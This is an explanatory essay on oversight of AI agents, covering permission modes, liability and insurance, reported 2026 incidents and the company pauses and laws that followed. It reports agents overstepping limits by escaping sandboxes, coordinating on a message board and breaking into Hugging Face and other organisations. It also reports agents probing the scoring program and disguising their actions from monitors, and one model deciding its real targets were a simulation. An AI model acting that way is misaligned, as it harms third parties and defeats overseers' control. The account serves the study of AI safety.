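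Permissions work better when they don't depend on someone paying attention. For example, auto mode is designed never to let an agent send code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To do so, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Asking users to make fewer, larger decisions may also help. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they show that people read the plans. Anthropic argues from its results that governments shouldn't require human approval of every action. The company has an obvious interest in avoiding such a rule, but its experiment suggests that the rule would achieve little.

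Most current uses are low-risk and reversible, which is the best reason to think that the harm so far has been limited. But if 0.8% of 100 million actions are irreversible, that is 800,000 actions that can't be undone. A reversible mistake also does lasting damage if nobody notices it in time. Mistakes in software are unusually easy to catch and undo, because developers can test it before release and restore an earlier version. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

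Anthropic scored the risk of each action separately, which could hide some dangers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that actions that are safe individually can be harmful in combination. For example, an agent could read a customer list and then email it to a stranger. Anthropic could not link the actions of its customers' agents into complete tasks, so it doesn't know how often this happens.

Agents may also make **fewer mistakes than people**. They don't get tired or hungry, and Feng and colleagues note that a person who doesn't understand a complex task can make the result worse by intervening. Anthropic found that, among Claude Code sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but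 the difference is consistent with the experiment, in which people caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had missed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

This is a good argument for replacing routine human approval with a better check, but a weaker one for leaving agents unsupervised. A lower error rate doesn't stop copies from failing together, and the volume of work may grow faster than the error rate falls. People recognized that the 1980 missile alarm was false by comparing separate warning systems. An automated check gives similar protection only if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Morris and colleagues also expect the type of risk to change as models improve. A more capable system will make fewer mistakes, but it may be better at deceiving the people who supervise it.

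Liability and insurance could restrain companies that would otherwise take too much risk. Chan and colleagues note that courts can already hold employers responsible for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and they argue that companies should likewise be held responsible for their agents. However, they doubt that the prospect of failure will hold companies back for long. Enthusiasm and investment create strong pressure to deploy, and the people harmed often have little say in the decision.

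Liability also works poorly when the possible damage exceeds what the firm is worth. Suppose a firm worth $10 million can save $100,000 a year by removing human checks, but that this creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, ten times the saving. But the firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and removing the checks looks profitable.

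A law that required the firm to insure against the full $1 billion would change this, because the premium would have to be at least $1 million a year, and the insurer would have good reason to demand that the firm keep the checks. Such a policy would be hard to price, though, because insurers normally estimate risk from past claims, which are of little use when developers replace their models every few months. Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. If thousands of firms use the same model, one fault could produce all their claims in the same week, and an insurer might refuse to cover those firms.

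## Incidents of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several serious cases of damage done by AI agents. The best documented cases happened while people were testing how well models could attack computers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without all the safeguards it puts on its public products. It intended each agent to work alone, with no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

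Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet, found one another and set up a message board. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also broke into an application on the cloud platform Modal and into one of OpenAI's research clusters.

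Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Most already had their flags but assumed the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

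In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face caught it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company linked its models to the attack the next day, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

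OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI hadn't been monitoring these tests. It improved the system after studying the incident, so the July version might not have done as well. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

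### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. The task was again to find a flag, this time in a fictional setting. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

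| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with the same name as the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials to enter more of its systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
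| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then took the 2026 date on the computers as evidence that somebody had staged the environment.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic judged that the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. In a later assessment, Anthropic criticised its models and itself more strongly, and acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

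The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported another case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet, again without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Faulty set-ups or faulty models?

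People made mistakes in most of these cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, left its best monitoring switched off, and failed to act on several warnings. Modal's technology chief said that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic and Irregular hadn't checked whether their test environment was offline.

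But the models' conduct mattered too. The three Claude models all had a connection they weren't meant to have, and only one stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic notes that this was its newest model, though three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better. At OpenAI, a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack rewarded agents for probing forbidden parts of their environment, and they did so more and more often.

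Persistence makes a poor set-up more dangerous. OpenAI reports that another model built for long tasks often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models stopped. Suppose one test environment in 100 has an opening that an agent would come across by chance, and the agent misuses it one time in 100. Damage then occurs in one run in 10,000. If a more persistent agent can find an opening in one environment in ten, and misuses half of those it finds, damage occurs in one run in 20, even if the staff are just as careful.

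Developers therefore need to fix both. A company can close a known connection quickly, but OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws. Better-behaved models would help with such flaws, but only if developers could tell before release how a model will behave. According to Anthropic's later assessment, this remains difficult.

### What a handful of cases can show

These cases show that agents can break into real organisations without anyone telling them to. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on AI, notes that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

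The cases don't show how often this happens. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic doesn't say how many runs actually reached the internet. If only 600 did, Claude misused an open connection in one of every 100. Four of the six runs also came from the same scenario. OpenAI's 700 attackers are even harder to turn into a rate because they recruited and encouraged one another, which makes them closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

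Most known cases come from security tests in which people told the models to attack something and removed safeguards that customers' models have. Ordinary users may therefore see such behaviour much less often. But in September, an OpenAI model in training used an outside chatbot without permission while trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a task unrelated to hacking. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours, because an automatic shutdown failed and caused confusion among the staff.

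In other cases that came to light in September, OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites went beyond their tasks. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that they found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

**Companies disclose incidents selectively**, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October, but the public knows the details of only a few of these incidents.

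Outside investigators can correct this only partly. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had also disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale.

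METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data would bring them closest to measuring how often such behaviour occurs, at least during training.

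### What the companies paused

OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic disclosed its pauses two weeks later. It told Axios that it needed time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run.

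| Company | What it paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Mostly after several weeks; some were still paused on 1 September |
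| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October, after 11 days |

Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to OODA Loop. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on new features.

The September pause followed the case of the outside chatbot. OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that agents reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the flaws and resumed training, but accepted that future models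 may find others.

Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood published a separate review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

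OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted a total of 25 days. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 17% in that time. The pauses probably delayed progress by less than this, since they covered only part of the companies' work. The new safeguards may slow development for longer. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or tested with tools, and it estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

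OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its next Astra release was GPT-6.2, on 17 November. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. In response, OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests. The pauses therefore gave the company time to improve its safeguards but didn't lead it to stop at a particular level of capability.

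### Should everyone slow down?

Some leaders of the top laboratories now want a limit that applies to every laboratory. Dario Amodei argued for slower progress in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic's stated reason is that alignment and security have to mature faster than capabilities advance. In its August post, the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The mechanism needs to be lawful because competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law, and verifiable because a company that secretly ignored the agreement would gain an advantage over the others.

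Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety standards (The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*). On 22 November he proposed limits that no developer would cross until researchers reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He fears that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace that research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal.

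Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer could use scaling laws to estimate before a large pretraining run whether the model would cross the limit. But perplexity misses much of what later training adds. A limit set just below GPT-5.2's result would have allowed nearly all the progress since GPT-4. The limits would have to depend mostly on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal, and he hasn't settled what those should be.

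A common limit could also help the companies proposing it by preserving their lead over smaller rivals. That is a reason for outsiders to set and check the limit, though the danger could still be real.

President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, have also opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers trained fewer large models. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Huang said that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived".

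The better argument against urgency is that AI may not be about to accelerate out of control. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's modest November figures strengthened the case of sceptics who hold this view. They think AI could still change society profoundly, but that people would have longer to respond. Others think there is very little time. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones notes that such short timelines are unusual even among researchers who worry about AI taking control.

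The incidents are good evidence that developers deployed agents internally before they could reliably contain them, which supports slowing down until containment improves. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself without human help, so they don't show which of these views is right. A developer who accepted the argument about containment but not the one about self-improvement would want a pause that ends when the safeguards pass a test, whatever the model's general capability.

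### What binds the companies

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It relies on industry self-regulation with four layers of oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The companies' safety policies are also voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own.

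Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, and compares such arrangements to the work of bank examiners. Unlike a bank, which can't send its examiners away, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR disclosed that one author of its report on Anthropic's research had received a job offer from the company during the project. The author turned it down, and METR's updated policy would require someone in that position to step aside.

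California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. None of these laws sets a general limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it.

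California's law might not have required a report about the Hugging Face break-in. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which could be disputed. Criminal law also fits the case poorly. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source, but US computer-crime law mainly covers people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and no person had told the agents to attack the company.

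The Democrats won sweeping victories in November's midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Trump could still veto any new federal limits.
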